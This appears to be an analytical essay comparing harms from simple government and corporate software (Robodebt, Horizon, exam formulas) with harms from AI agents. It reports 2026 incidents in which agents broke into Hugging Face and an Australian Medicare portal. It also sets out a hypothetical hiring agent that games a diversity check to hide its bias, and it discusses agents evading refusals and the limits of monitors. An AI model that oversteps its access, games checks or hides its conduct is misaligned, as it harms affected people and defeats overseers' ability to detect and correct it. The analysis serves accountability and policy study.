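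Even a severe physical injury can be hard to attribute if nobody compares cases. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients at several hospitals. The manufacturer at first told hospitals that an overdose was impossible, and a hospital with one injured patient had little evidence to dispute this. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, which applies Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability to the accidents, notes that the American regulator changed its reporting requirements for radiation equipment afterwards. Reporting lets a regulator compare cases across hospitals and see a pattern that a single hospital would miss.

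An organisation may leave a fault uncorrected even after a comparison reveals it. Robodebt ran for about 18 months before its problems became public, and for almost three years after that. In May 2005, a newspaper reported the Colorado rule that denied insurance to cancer patients, but programmers didn't correct it until March 2007. The delays in the table therefore include both the time a fault stayed hidden and the time an organisation resisted or neglected it once it was known.

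Institutional embedding matters most in the second period. Australian officials had promised savings, the Post Office had convictions to defend, and both had organised staff and legal powers around their software's output. England's exam regulator had a complete set of replacement grades and had been using the formula's results for only a few days. Withdrawing those results would have been much harder after ten years, with universities and employers relying on them.

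### The faults that nobody has found

Every settled case in the table is one that somebody exposed. In 2008, Citron described Colorado as a worst case, but warned that a system with less dramatic errors might be more dangerous because nobody would necessarily find its illegal rules.

An invented example shows how much this can distort a list of scandals. Suppose there are 200 faulty systems. Half have conspicuous faults, with a 25 per cent chance of exposure each year, and half have quiet ones, with a 2 per cent chance. After ten years, the results would look like this:

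| Type of fault | Systems | Exposed within ten years | Average delay among those exposed | True average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 94 | 3.4 years | 4 years |
| Quiet | 100 | 18 | 5.3 years | 50 years |

About five in six known scandals would involve conspicuous faults, even though quiet faults are equally common. Quiet faults would also seem to last only about two years longer than conspicuous ones, when the real difference is 46 years. Comparing Robodebt with Horizon may similarly understate how much it matters whether victims can check a result.

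Selection can also create false patterns. Public bodies own all five systems whose cases are settled, and private companies own the two whose cases are open. Companies may be slower to admit faults, but faults in government systems may also be easier for outsiders to expose, because ombudsmen, parliamentary committees and public inquiries can demand government records. The table can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show how often faulty systems are corrected within a week, since an agency that fixes an error before anyone complains rarely makes the news.

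The same problem affects any comparison with AI agents. Hardly any have been in use for ten years, so the failures on record are mostly the conspicuous ones. The shortage of known slow harms is therefore weak evidence that agents don't cause them.

### Clerks, petrol and pesticides

If access to evidence and an organisation's willingness to act on it set the delay, the explanation should also work where no algorithm is involved, and it does. Citron cites a 1976 federal court ruling that delays in a disability benefits appeals process run by people had denied applicants their right to fair procedure.

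British state pensions are a closer parallel to Robodebt. In 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions estimated that it had underpaid about 134,000 pensioners, mostly women, by more than £1 billion in total. Some errors dated back to 1985. The rules were complicated, and caseworkers had to notice when an event such as a husband's retirement or death entitled a woman to a higher pension, which they often failed to do. Underpaid women had no reason to suspect a mistake because they didn't know the correct amount. These errors lasted longer than Horizon's, and better automation would probably have prevented many of them.

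Industrial products can have the same profile. Companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and refinery workers died of lead poisoning the next year. The United States did not ban the fuel completely for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. Lead lowers children's intelligence test scores by a few points on average, so no child can prove what her own score would have been, and some of the lead in her blood may have come from paint or water pipes. For decades, the industry paid for much of the research on whether leaded petrol was safe. According to the review in Comment, O'Neil likens the undetected failures of models to the damage that the pesticide DDT did before the biologist Rachel Carson traced it.

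So diffuse, delayed and hard-to-attribute harm doesn't require an algorithm, let alone an agent. This weakens both the claim that only AI agents cause such harm and the rival explanation that scale, opacity and institutional embedding cause it. Those three factors describe how large organisations can do harm without noticing or admitting it. They would apply to a tobacco company as well as to a welfare agency, so they can't show that software is especially dangerous.

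Software still makes some difference, mainly because it repeats its mistakes exactly. If 100 clerks handle 1,000 cases each and one of them misreads a rule, 1,000 people get the wrong decision, but if a programmer misreads it, all 100,000 do. Citron adds that staff who rely on a program may lose the skill to check it, and that agencies may prefer policies that are easy to turn into code. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) go further and argue that automation undermines the expertise and flexibility that justify giving agencies power. They want agencies to use only technology that strengthens those qualities.

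A software fault that repeats exactly is also easier to confirm once someone looks for it, and changing one rule may be enough to stop it. The British pensions department had no single rule to change, and had to look through old files for individual caseworkers' mistakes.

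## What do goal-directed agents add?

Ordinary software applies the same rules to every case, so an investigator who finds a faulty rule has found the fault in all of them. An AI agent chooses its steps for each task, so it can cause harm without following a faulty rule. Agents might therefore cause harm through mechanisms that simpler systems lack, which is the mechanism version of the claim. They might also make harm worse, more diffuse, slower to appear or harder to trace. These effects are separate, and most of the agent features that researchers blame for harm produce only one or two of them.

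### Unforeseen methods and evaded checks

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform to turn a profit, how often it must seek the user's consent, and whether it may pass work to other agents. If the user gives no instructions on these points, the agent decides them by how it acts.

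Chan and colleagues (2023) treat this freedom as one reason companies want agents. A more agentic system searches a larger set of solutions, so it can find one that no person would have thought of. Their example is the apparently confusing move AlphaGo played in beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. Outside a board game, the larger set also includes solutions that hurt other people.

Officials wrote down Robodebt's method, income averaging, in advance, so government lawyers could object to it months before the first notice went out. When an agent has yet to find its method, reviewers can only set limits beforehand or judge the method afterwards.

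Unforeseen methods are therefore another cause of harm, but that harm may as easily be obvious as subtle. It was obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. They were looking for answers that would help them pass a test, according to Fortune (2026).

Agents can also change course when something blocks them. If Michigan had required staff to approve every fraud finding, its MiDAS program would have produced the same findings and waited for approval. An agent may look for a way around a refusal, and Reed and colleagues warn that it might break free of constraints that keep it from its goal. After an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website in June 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept no for an answer" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's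 Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*).

This ability can change the form of harm as well as its cause. Suppose a company checks that at least 40 per cent of the people on each hiring shortlist are women. A biased scoring formula fails the check, and the company finds the bias. An agent whose goal is to get its shortlists approved might add enough women to pass, then mark them down at interview, which nobody measures. The shortlists would pass, and the bias would be harder to find than if there had been no check.

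People evade checks too, as Robodebt's officials did when they left income averaging out of the draft for Cabinet. But Robodebt's software could not have hidden anything by itself, whereas an agent might, even if everyone who ran it was honest. Of the features researchers attribute to agents, I think this ability to hide things gives the best reason to expect harms that stay hidden longer.

### Long chains and fast actions

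An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026), Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues warn that multi-step planning can amplify a minor bias, which then spreads through every dependent task.

Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake at each step, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake in *n* steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If the agent catches nine in ten of its mistakes before they do damage, the chance that at least one gets through falls to 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

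| Steps | Chance of a mistake, no checking | Chance of a mistake, nine in ten caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 50 | 39 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 200 | 87 per cent | 18 per cent |

Checking intermediate results matters at least as much as the number of steps. Qi and colleagues describe a stage in which an agent evaluates its own results and asks a person to confirm them when its confidence drops. An agent that does this well could make fewer lasting mistakes than a shorter process that checks nothing.

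Errors can compound without agency, but agency changes where an investigator has to look. Robodebt went wrong at the same point every time, whereas an agent might go wrong at step 12 for one customer and step 90 for another, much as caseworkers made different mistakes with British pensions. Caseworkers' mistakes are limited to their own files. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?*, a study of the tools developers have built for agents, that an alignment failure in a widely used language model would reach every agent that runs on it. Agents' mistakes could thus be as irregular as caseworkers' and as widespread as a formula's, which would make a pattern across cases hard to see.

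Speed mainly affects severity. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour, while a reviewer who needs two minutes for each can check 30. Chan and colleagues (2024) worry that an agent could do significant damage before anyone notices. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of monitoring people who act for others would work at such speed.

Simple software is also fast. MiDAS alone made about 60 fraud findings a day, and the exam formula set hundreds of thousands of grades for release on one morning. But a reviewer can examine a formula once and learn how it will treat everyone, while she learns much less about an agent's next hundred actions from approving its first hundred. Speed also tends to make damage happen sooner rather than delay it.

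Developers can use software to monitor agents in real time, but Chan and colleagues note that this catches only immediately recognisable problems, such as a breach of a clear rule. Monitoring might stop an agent from entering a forbidden website but would probably miss a slight preference for one group of applicants. As monitoring improves, a growing share of the remaining harm may therefore be slow and diffuse.

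### Sub-agents and unskilled users

An agent can hand parts of its task to other agents, or start copies of itself. Reed and colleagues compare this to assembling and running a team of experts, and warn that the agent might recruit untrustworthy members. Chan and colleagues add that each sub-agent is another point of failure, and that stopping the original agent may not stop the others. When they wrote in 2024, there was no reliable way to tell whether an agent had created a sub-agent.

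Sub-agents can make a harm worse and harder to attribute. Attribution is also difficult in organisations without agents, and this "problem of many hands" is much older than AI. Robodebt used private debt collectors, for example. But a government department has contracts with its debt collectors, while a sub-agent might exist for only a few minutes and leave no record unless someone has arranged to keep one.

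Programs that did not create one another can also interact in harmful ways. Chan and colleagues cite the flash crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading programs reacted to each other's trades. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents.

Some evidence suggests that AI is helping to extend what agents can do. Stein studied tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to websites, files and other software. The share of new servers (the programs that supply these tools) that showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. This shows that people are using AI to write tools faster, but it isn't evidence that agents are creating other agents without permission.

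Agents also reduce the skill their users need. A person who has to guide a program step by step can achieve only what she understands, but an agent may complete a task that is beyond her. Chan and colleagues think this could make severe harms more frequent by letting untrained people do serious harm that once required experts. It could also increase the number of suspects, since almost anyone might be behind a convincing fraud, whereas only Centrelink could have sent a genuine Robodebt notice.

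Honest users may instead discover an agent's mistakes late. Someone who has an agent prepare her tax return may be unable to spot a mistake in it and learn of it only when the tax office writes to her two years later. Ordinary tax software can cause the same delay, so agents would extend an existing problem to more kinds of work.

### The incidents of 2026

The two best-documented incidents involving agents in 2026 had little in common with Robodebt.

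| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11 to 13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Who noticed it first | Hugging Face, during the attack | OpenAI, on 11 August |
| When OpenAI linked it to its own agents | 20 July | 11 August |
| When OpenAI told the organisation affected | 20 or 21 July | 10 September |
| When the public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible | 21 July | 24 September |

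Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. At the time, it did not know who was responsible. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI made the connection after contacting Hugging Face about credentials it had found in its own investigation.

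The Medicare incident took much longer to discover. While researching medical spending, the agent entered a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The website held aggregate data rather than individual patients' records, according to Jose and Thomas. Government systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI found it 54 days later and took another 30 days to report it.

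Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI wrote to an inbox where the public can report security problems at Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. Staff checked that inbox daily and saw the message almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

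Nobody recognised the Medicare breach for weeks, but agency explains little of that delay, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records from the start. OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and an earlier review could have found it sooner. The company later began monitoring its models in real time during tests. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), OpenAI's head of strategy, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that this monitoring had allowed the company to report another improper access, to a New South Wales government database, within 48 hours.

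Neither harm was diffuse. Each had a date, an identifiable target and a single company behind it, and an investigator didn't need to compare thousands of cases to see that something had gone wrong. Both incidents came to light within months, compared with over four years for Robodebt and almost twenty for Horizon. This is partly because a break-in has a victim with reason to look for it, and computer systems usually record who has used them.

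### What a log can trace

By late August, six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune (2026). The Royal Commission reported on Robodebt more than three years after the scheme ended. This comparison slightly favours agents, because the Royal Commission had to reconstruct years of decisions by people, while OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only one week.

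Agents can be unusually easy to trace. If a clerk misreads a pension rule, the file contains her decision but not what she was thinking or which page she read. A formula can be recalculated, but its output doesn't show who approved the formula. An agent's activity log can record every website it visits, every instruction it sends to another program and every reply. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents' activities may be easier to monitor than people's, because most agents run through a few companies that can see all their inputs and outputs.

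The proposed identifiers could link an agent's requests to its user, developer and deployer (the company that operates it). With identifiers, Hugging Face might have learned within minutes whose agents it was dealing with. An identifier would help only if neither the agent nor a user with something to hide could remove it. Someone who runs a downloadable model on her own computer may use neither logs nor identifiers.

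A full log shows what an agent did more reliably than why. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that need not be true. Investigators may therefore know exactly which agent caused a harm without knowing whether the fault lies in its training, its instructions or its tools. Even the basic facts can need correcting. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its account of outside parties' role two weeks after its first statement about the attack, and one of those parties remained unidentified.

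Diffuse and delayed harms are harder to trace through logs than break-ins are. A biased hiring agent might do damage for five years before anyone asks about it. Chan and colleagues say that logs may have to outlast the agents they describe, and that investigators may need to combine the logs of several agents if each took over the previous one's work. Keeping such records for years seriously threatens privacy, because an agent's log can reveal almost everything its user has been doing. When Chan and colleagues wrote, some providers promised business customers that they would keep no logs, or delete them after a few days.

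It also matters who holds the log. Fujitsu's error log could have cleared many sub-postmasters, but they couldn't get it. OpenAI's records were also out of the Australian government's reach until the company chose to search them and report what it found. Infobae reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, told the same parliamentary committee it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian websites, but outsiders can't easily check this.

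Australia intends to rely less on companies to report AI incidents voluntarily. On 10 November the government accepted the 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, one of which asks it to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government did not publish the review's findings. A duty to report would have shortened the 30 days after OpenAI found the breach, but not the 54 days before that, when nobody was looking for it.

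### Would slow harms be visible yet?

Someone who believes that agents cause diffuse harm can reply that agents are too new for the 2026 record to prove anything, and that their worst effects in hiring or lending may not appear until the 2030s.

Stein, who studied 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, writes that structural risks "are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". These risks arise when agents replace people on a large scale, and examples include agents overwhelming emergency phone lines or triggering a bank run together. The statement comes from Stein's review of earlier research. The study itself counted tools and downloads and didn't look for harms, so the statement is a well-informed judgement rather than a measurement.

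Slow harms might be rare so far partly because software and other computing work accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of downloads. A programming mistake often becomes obvious when the program fails, but a biased refusal of a job or loan has no such visible sign. The conditions for slow harms are also recent, since tools that let agents change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use in 16 months. Stein could not see whether people used the tools they downloaded, and the data leave out tools that companies build for their own use.

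If a quiet fault has a 2 per cent chance of coming to light each year, as in the earlier invented example, the absence of known cases would be good evidence that such faults aren't common, but almost no evidence about whether a few exist. If 100 agent systems had been running with such faults for two years, the chance that none had come to light would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. With ten faulty systems, it would be 67 per cent. If the chance of exposure were only 0.2 per cent a year, even 100 faulty systems would probably have escaped notice.

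The reply is right that a lack of evidence doesn't show agents are harmless. But it doesn't show they are harmful either, since people could say the same about any new technology. For now, the case that agents cause more diffuse harm rests on the mechanisms, especially the possibility that agents adapt to checks.

### Does a learning agent leave nobody answerable?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. We usually hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour. The makers of a learning machine lose some of that ability, because its behaviour depends on what it learns after they release it. The machine can't take the blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that for some harms nobody is responsible.

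Suppose a hiring agent learns over three years to reject applicants from one part of a city. Its developer never saw the data it learned from, and the employer asked only for good staff. Neither wanted this result or could have predicted it in detail.

Critics reply that the people who chose to build and use the agent are still accountable for it. Chan and colleagues cite Goetze (2022), who accepts that designers are far removed from what their systems do but holds them accountable however autonomous the systems are. Chan and colleagues compare developers and deployers to an employer whom a court holds liable for hiring an unsuitable person who then harms a customer, even if the employer did not know what the employee would do.

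I find this convincing for most cases, partly because foresight can be general. The employer in the example could not have predicted which district the agent would learn to avoid, but hiring software is well known to learn biases, and the employer could have checked the agent's rejections each year. Experience also reduces the gap. Before 2026, a developer might have called it unforeseeable that an agent doing research would break into someone's computer system, but nobody can say so now.

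Reed and colleagues take the gap more seriously. The law does not make people responsible for everything their human agents or machines do, and liability generally depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took. Because each firm in an agent's supply chain may know only part of the risk, they suggest that the organisation using the agent should remain primarily responsible, with the other firms sharing responsibility according to what they knew and could have prevented. The same difficulty arose with SCHUFA's credit scores, which involved one bureau and one bank, so agents seem to enlarge this gap rather than create it.

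The law can also assign responsibility without deciding who deserves blame. According to Reed and colleagues, a United Nations model law on automated contracting makes the user of a system responsible for the contracts it makes, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. That rule works equally well for a vending machine and an AI agent.

In the Medicare case, no one disputed who should be held accountable. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force. Kwon told the parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough.

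Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. Federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to the same report. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who studies catastrophic risks, argued that governments should start by enforcing existing laws against unauthorised access to computers, Jose and Thomas reported. Such laws generally require that a person meant to gain access, which is hard to prove if only an agent chose to do so.

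The Australian government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent this kind of conduct. Prosecutors could then ask whether a company had taken proper precautions, and wouldn't have to prove that anyone wanted the break-in. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

The same obstacle appeared in Robodebt, which used no machine learning, yet it was still hard to prove what individual officials had in mind. With an agent, an investigator is less likely to find a person who chose the harmful act itself. In the Medicare case, though, people at OpenAI decided what the agent could access, how closely to watch it and when to tell the Australian government.

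## Do the counterexamples defeat the claim or only its strongest version?

Horizon, Robodebt and the other cases of simple software are evidence against the claim that agency produces its own kind of harm, but how strong that evidence is depends on the version of the claim.

### From one case to a general conclusion

Someone who thinks the cases refute the claim completely would have to argue roughly as follows:

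1. Horizon caused harm that was diffuse, delayed and hard to attribute.
2. Horizon had very little agency.
3. So agency is not necessary for harm of this kind.
4. If agency is not necessary for it, more agency does not make it more likely or more severe.
5. If more agency does not do that, agency adds no causes of harm of its own.

The first two premises are well supported. Many sub-postmasters quietly covered small false shortfalls, the fault took almost twenty years to come out, courts blamed the wrong people, and the program only kept accounts. The third step follows from them, which is enough to defeat the exclusive version of the claim.

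A defender might answer that a prison sentence is not diffuse because the prisoner notices it, but this applies to the convictions and not to the small payments. She could also narrow the definition, perhaps by calling a harm diffuse only if nobody could have known its cause. That would exclude Horizon, because Fujitsu's engineers knew of faults, but it would also exclude any harm that an agent is known to have caused.

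The fourth step is a mistake. People who have never smoked get lung cancer, but smoking still makes it far more likely. Similarly, harm from non-agentic algorithms doesn't show whether agency raises the risk.

The fifth step fails for a different reason. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face by a method nobody had given them, and the company noticed within days. Agency can therefore add a cause of harm even if slow and hidden harms stay as common as before.

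### Most of the cases, but a lower risk

Suppose a country uses 1,000 non-agentic systems and 100 agentic ones to make decisions about people. After ten years, investigators have found diffuse, delayed and hard-to-attribute harm in 15 of them. These numbers are invented.

| | Systems | Systems with such harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 1,000 | 10 | 1 per cent |
| Agentic | 100 | 5 | 5 per cent |

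Two-thirds of the scandals involve systems with little agency, but an agentic system is five times as likely to cause one.

Both facts matter to a government. If agency explains the difference, lowering the agentic systems' risk to the 1 per cent of the others would prevent four of the 15 cases. Making all the simple systems safe would prevent ten.

The result depends heavily on the number of systems, which is the figure people are least likely to know. If there had been only 200 non-agentic systems, the same ten cases would mean a risk of 5 per cent, and agency would seem to make no difference. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about self-driving cars, whose crash counts are a poor measure of risk unless one also knows how far the cars have driven. With so few cases, chance also matters, and a standard calculation puts the true ratio anywhere between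 about 1.7 and 14.

Researchers sometimes find a substitute for the missing figure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven by automated vehicles in California, and it estimates deepfake use from the number of people who have bookmarked the software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Welfare software has no obvious equivalent, because agencies often don't disclose that they use it. A public register of automated systems, which campaigners in Australia want for other reasons, would help provide one.

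Existing incident records can't settle how harms from agents compare with harms from non-agentic algorithms. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 entries but excludes conventional eligibility classifiers, so it can't be used to compare agents with credit scores. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) warns that public incident databases probably undercount harms that build up slowly, the kind at issue here.

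### Splitting the same systems by scale

The fivefold difference might come from something agentic systems happen to share. Suppose half of them operate on a large scale, compared with 8 per cent of non-agentic systems.

| | Non-agentic | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Large scale | 8 of 80 (10 per cent) | 5 of 50 (10 per cent) |
| Small scale | 2 of 920 (0.2 per cent) | 0 of 50 (0 per cent) |
| All | 10 of 1,000 (1 per cent) | 5 of 100 (5 per cent) |

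When systems of similar scale are compared, agency makes no visible difference to risk. Large systems have the same risk whether or not they are agentic. There are no cases among the 50 small agentic systems, but at the 0.2 per cent rate we would expect only a tenth of a case, so we can't infer a difference in risk from the zero.

A hidden factor has to be strong to do this. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives a formula for the strength it needs if it is to explain the whole of a risk ratio *R*:

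R + √(R × (R − 1))

To account for a ratio of 5, a factor would have to be about 9.5 times as common among agentic systems and also multiply the risk of harm by about 9.5. If one of these numbers is lower, the other must be higher. In the table, large scale is only about six times as common among agentic systems, but it multiplies the risk by about 46.

Whether to split the systems by scale depends on why the agents are large. If the companies would have reached as many people with simpler programs, the harm is due to scale rather than agency. But agents may be large because they can do a whole job without staff, which makes them cheap to use everywhere. In that case agency causes harm partly through scale, and splitting the table hides the effect. The graded version would still fail as usually stated, "other things being equal", but a government deciding whether to let agents spread should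 care about the 5 per cent.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, come closest to comparing real systems by autonomy. They sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of failure between people and AI systems. They counted autonomy as low if the user took part in each of the system's actions, and as high if the system led and the user only delegated, approved or watched. All 12 types occurred at both levels of autonomy.

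Autonomy did change how far a failure reached and whether anyone could undo it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist, the journalist could close the window. When a coding agent deleted a company's database, the founder learned of it afterwards. An Amazon agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, cutting off people who had never dealt with the agent.

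This supports the graded version on severity. It gives less support on delay or diffuseness, because the high-autonomy failures in these examples were sudden and easy to trace to a particular agent. The study contains only incidents, so it can't give rates, and even its low-autonomy systems are far more agentic than Horizon.

### Were the counterexamples free of agency?

Chan and colleagues can fairly reply that they never claimed only agents cause diffuse harms, so the counterexamples don't refute their position. The counterexamples still matter, because a legislature that regulated only agents would be acting as if that claim were true.

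Another reply is that some of the counterexamples are partly agentic. Chan and colleagues consider a simple predictor more agentic if training leads it to shift users' interests. That is a good reason to leave social media feeds out of the argument, which needs only one counterexample. But if people call a system agentic because its harm was subtle, no counterexample could succeed. To avoid this, they have to judge a system's agency from its design and training before looking at what it did.

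The deepest objection is that the institution was the real agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) draws on his work with the philosopher Philip Pettit to argue that some organisations are agents in their own right. Economists explain what a firm does by assuming that it pursues profit, and some international relations theorists also treat states as having goals. List argues that if we can't explain an organisation's behaviour without ascribing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has them. Pedestrians who happen to share a street aren't an agent in this sense, because treating them as one explains nothing.

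On List's account, an agent has something like beliefs and goals, and can act on them. Australia's Department of Human Services fits this description well. It took its records to mean that people had been overpaid, wanted the money back, and sent out demands. If the department was an agent, Robodebt was not a case of harm without agency.

Pointing to the agency of the institution that uses an algorithm changes the subject, because the claim is about the agency of software. A company that uses an AI agent for hiring has goals, just as a welfare department does, so institutional agency can't explain any difference between the two cases. List himself suggests that less autonomous systems may be best seen as advanced tools, which is what the Robodebt rule was. If the user's goals made a tool agentic, every program an organisation ran would be agentic, and the claim would no longer be about AI.

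The objection does show that Robodebt and Horizon each involved a goal-directed agent. Credit scoring comes closer to harm without one. When many lenders share one score, none of them wants the same creditworthy people to be rejected everywhere, and the lenders together are too loosely connected to be an agent in List's sense.

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) offers a way to describe such cases. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever participants carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade her alone. Critch's main concern is an imagined economy of AI-run companies whose competition gradually drives humanity extinct,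 which is very different from a refused car loan. But in both cases, correcting one participant may achieve little. If one lender adopts a fairer score, for example, only its own applicants benefit.

Critch warns against treating these processes as agents, and regards agent-based and structural explanations as complementary. One could explain Robodebt by what the department wanted, or by the promised savings and the pressure on officials, which might have produced something similar under other ministers.

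Treating institutions as agents can also help assign responsibility. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) argues that holding an organisation responsible may close the gap left when no individual is responsible enough for a harm. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch tax office instead argued that it had not discriminated because no human had personally decided to, and that the cause was a poorly understood model. The data protection authority replied that an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for how it uses the results.

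### Agency might multiply the effect of embedding

Institutional embedding and agency may also work together. The figures in another invented example are the chances that a faulty system keeps causing harm for more than five years.

| | Non-agentic | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation can easily reverse the results | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Staff, rules and legal powers depend on the results | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |

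Embedding matters more here because it multiplies the risk by five, while agency only doubles it. But agency adds five percentage points of risk where embedding is deep and only one where it is shallow. Someone who studied only simple software would correctly conclude that embedding was enough to make a fault persist, but would miss the effect of agency.

An agent that learned to pass its checks could increase the harm done by an organisation that already resists bad news, because less bad news would reach it. Agency could also reduce the harm if agents' logs made faults easier to prove. Nobody has measured either effect. If agency does multiply the harm such organisations do, agents need the most scrutiny in places such as welfare offices and criminal courts, where simple programs have already done lasting damage.

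### Rules based on use and rules based on agency

Some rules apply because of what a system is used for. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including decisions about public benefits, education and credit. Data protection law gives people rights over significant automated decisions. Other rules, mostly still proposals, would apply because a system is an agent. They would require identifiers and activity logs, and impose extra duties above some threshold of autonomy.

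The table assumes that each kind of rule had been in force, and enforced, when and where each harm happened. The entries are judgements.

| Harm | High-risk list | Right to an explanation and appeal | Rules for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt and Michigan's fraud findings | Probably not: the list covers benefits, but the Act excludes rules that people wrote out in full | Partly: an explanation could expose the averaging, but appeals fix one case at a time | No |
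| Dutch risk model | Yes | Partly: a parent might learn why officials chose her file | No |
| Horizon | No: bookkeeping is not on the list | No: it made no decisions about people | No |
| 2020 exam formula | Probably not: the list covers grading, but this was a fixed formula | Partly: pupils already had something to compare | No |
| Credit scores | Often, but perhaps not the simplest models | Partly: it explains one refusal, not a pattern | No |
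| Feeds ranked by clicks | No: other EU law covers them | No | Only if the threshold is very low |
| Break-ins by OpenAI's agents | No: neither task was on the list | No: nobody received a decision | Yes |

Rules for agents would have missed almost every harm that simple software caused. The high-risk list covers the right uses but also does badly, mainly because of how the Act defines AI. Rules for any automated decision avoid that problem, and the bill before Australia's parliament would apply such rules to government agencies. None of these three kinds of rule covers Horizon. A duty to disclose known errors whenever someone relies on computer evidence would have done more for its victims.

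Use-based rules have a weakness too, because someone has to know the use in advance. Chan and colleagues complained in 2023 that European and British plans classified systems by use and did not cover the development of agents that could work in many fields. OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending when it entered the Medicare website, so no list of dangerous uses would have singled it out. The AI Act's separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which Reed and colleagues say include monitoring and incident reporting, come closer to covering such a case. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) give agents their own category and argue that the major regulations predate agents, though their firm sells audits and so benefits from new categories.

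Perez provides some evidence that the two groups of systems need different remedies. He asked what was missing in cases where someone could have stopped a harmful system and nobody did. For economic and societal harms it was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to order a halt, while for agentic systems it was mostly the technical ability to stop them. Robodebt fits the first pattern, since the department could have switched off its program at any time. Only seven of the 40 AI laws and other governance documents he surveyed contained binding requirements about stopping systems.

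A threshold of autonomy would be hard to set. Wang and colleagues found that what a user can see, stop or undo depends on how a company sets the agent up, so the same model doing the same task may be above or below the threshold. A company could also stay below it by having an employee approve every action, but approval doesn't guarantee that the actions are correct. Michigan's investigators approved thousands of fraud findings that the state later reversed.

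Logs would help investigators, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident databases contain no activity logs and no details of the tools an agent used. Companies also have a reason not to keep good logs. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm can plausibly say it did not know about a problem if it barely monitors its AI, whereas close monitoring creates evidence against it. A voluntary logging scheme would therefore tend to attract the companies that need it least.
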